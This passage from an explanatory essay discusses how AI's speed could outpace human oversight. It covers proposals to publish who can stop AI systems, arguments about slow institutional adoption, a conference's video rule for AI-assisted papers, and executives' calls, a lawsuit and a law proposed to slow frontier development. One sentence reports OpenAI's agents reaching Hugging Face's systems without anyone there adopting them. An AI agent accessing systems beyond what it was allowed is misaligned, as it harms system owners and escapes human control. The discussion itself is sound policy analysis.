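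The proposals are untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the published times, and they disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review. They also concede that the power to stop a system depends on having the technical means to do so. Publishing who holds which powers is the least ambitious part of the plan and the easiest to defend, because a laboratory could do it almost immediately without slowing down.

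Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are less worried that people will suddenly lose the time to respond. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic program, for example, still has to train its doctors, rewrite its procedures and agree with its insurer on who is liable. If this is right, most of society will have years to notice problems.

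This is a good reason to doubt that doubling research speed will double the speed of everything else. It is less reassuring about agents with access to computer networks, because the agents at OpenAI reached Hugging Face's systems without waiting for anyone there to adopt them. Slow change also helps only if people use the time, and the Australian government let Robodebt run for years. Kapoor and colleagues call for institutional reform rather than relying on slowness.

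### Five papers and a video

Mathematicians and computer scientists have a similar problem. Software can check a proof line by line, so researchers can be certain a proof is correct even if nobody understands why it works. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

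The committee responded by making papers harder to submit. Each author may submit no more than five, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so the rules aren't meant to slow down the writing.

Requiring a video is better targeted than a compulsory delay would be, because an author could spend a month's wait on something else but must learn at least enough about a proof to explain it. The requirement also gives the extra work to the author, who benefits from the fast machine, instead of to the reviewers. However, a determined author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote, and a short video can't show whether someone could answer a hard question. The rules are experimental, so it is too early to say whether they protect understanding or only add work.

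A software company could try something similar by having a programmer explain each important change to a colleague before release. This would limit how much code the company could release, and it might reasonably skip the explanation for minor changes, such as a button's colour.

### Could developers slow down together?

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly, and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

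None of them offered to slow down alone. They are in the same position as the two trading firms in the payoff example, each of which does better by buying speed whatever the other does. They have also spent heavily on the assumption that the race will continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026.

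An agreement between the companies might be illegal. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The claim may fail, since people can say the same thing without having agreed to do anything. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products, and a slowdown could look like that to customers.

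A law that imposed the same wait on every company would largely avoid this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another. 虎嗅网 reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed that the US Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which the company couldn't use the model to develop the next one. In the earlier example, the four-month review ended one month after the successor was ready. If the laboratory needed the new model to build the successor, the review would instead end two months before the successor was ready with a 90-day wait, or one month before with a 60-day wait.

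Delay can also do harm. If a new model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a 90-day pause delays that treatment equally, about 2,500 people die whom the treatment would have saved. This is the strongest argument against a general pause, and it has the same form as the case for emergency braking. The argument's strength depends partly on whether Kapoor and colleagues are right about organisations. If hospitals are still two years behind in using the models they already have, patients may lose little when the next one arrives three months late.

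The other objection is that waiting helps rivals who don't wait. A US law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories, and Amodei himself says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. He thinks the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other's compliance before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. They suggest that binding limits take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, so that nobody has to slow down first. This wouldn't solve the problem of a strong competitor who never signs.

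A laboratory that is six months ahead of every competitor outside the agreement can spend three months on checking and still be ahead, but one that is only two weeks ahead can't. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep before those competitors catch up.
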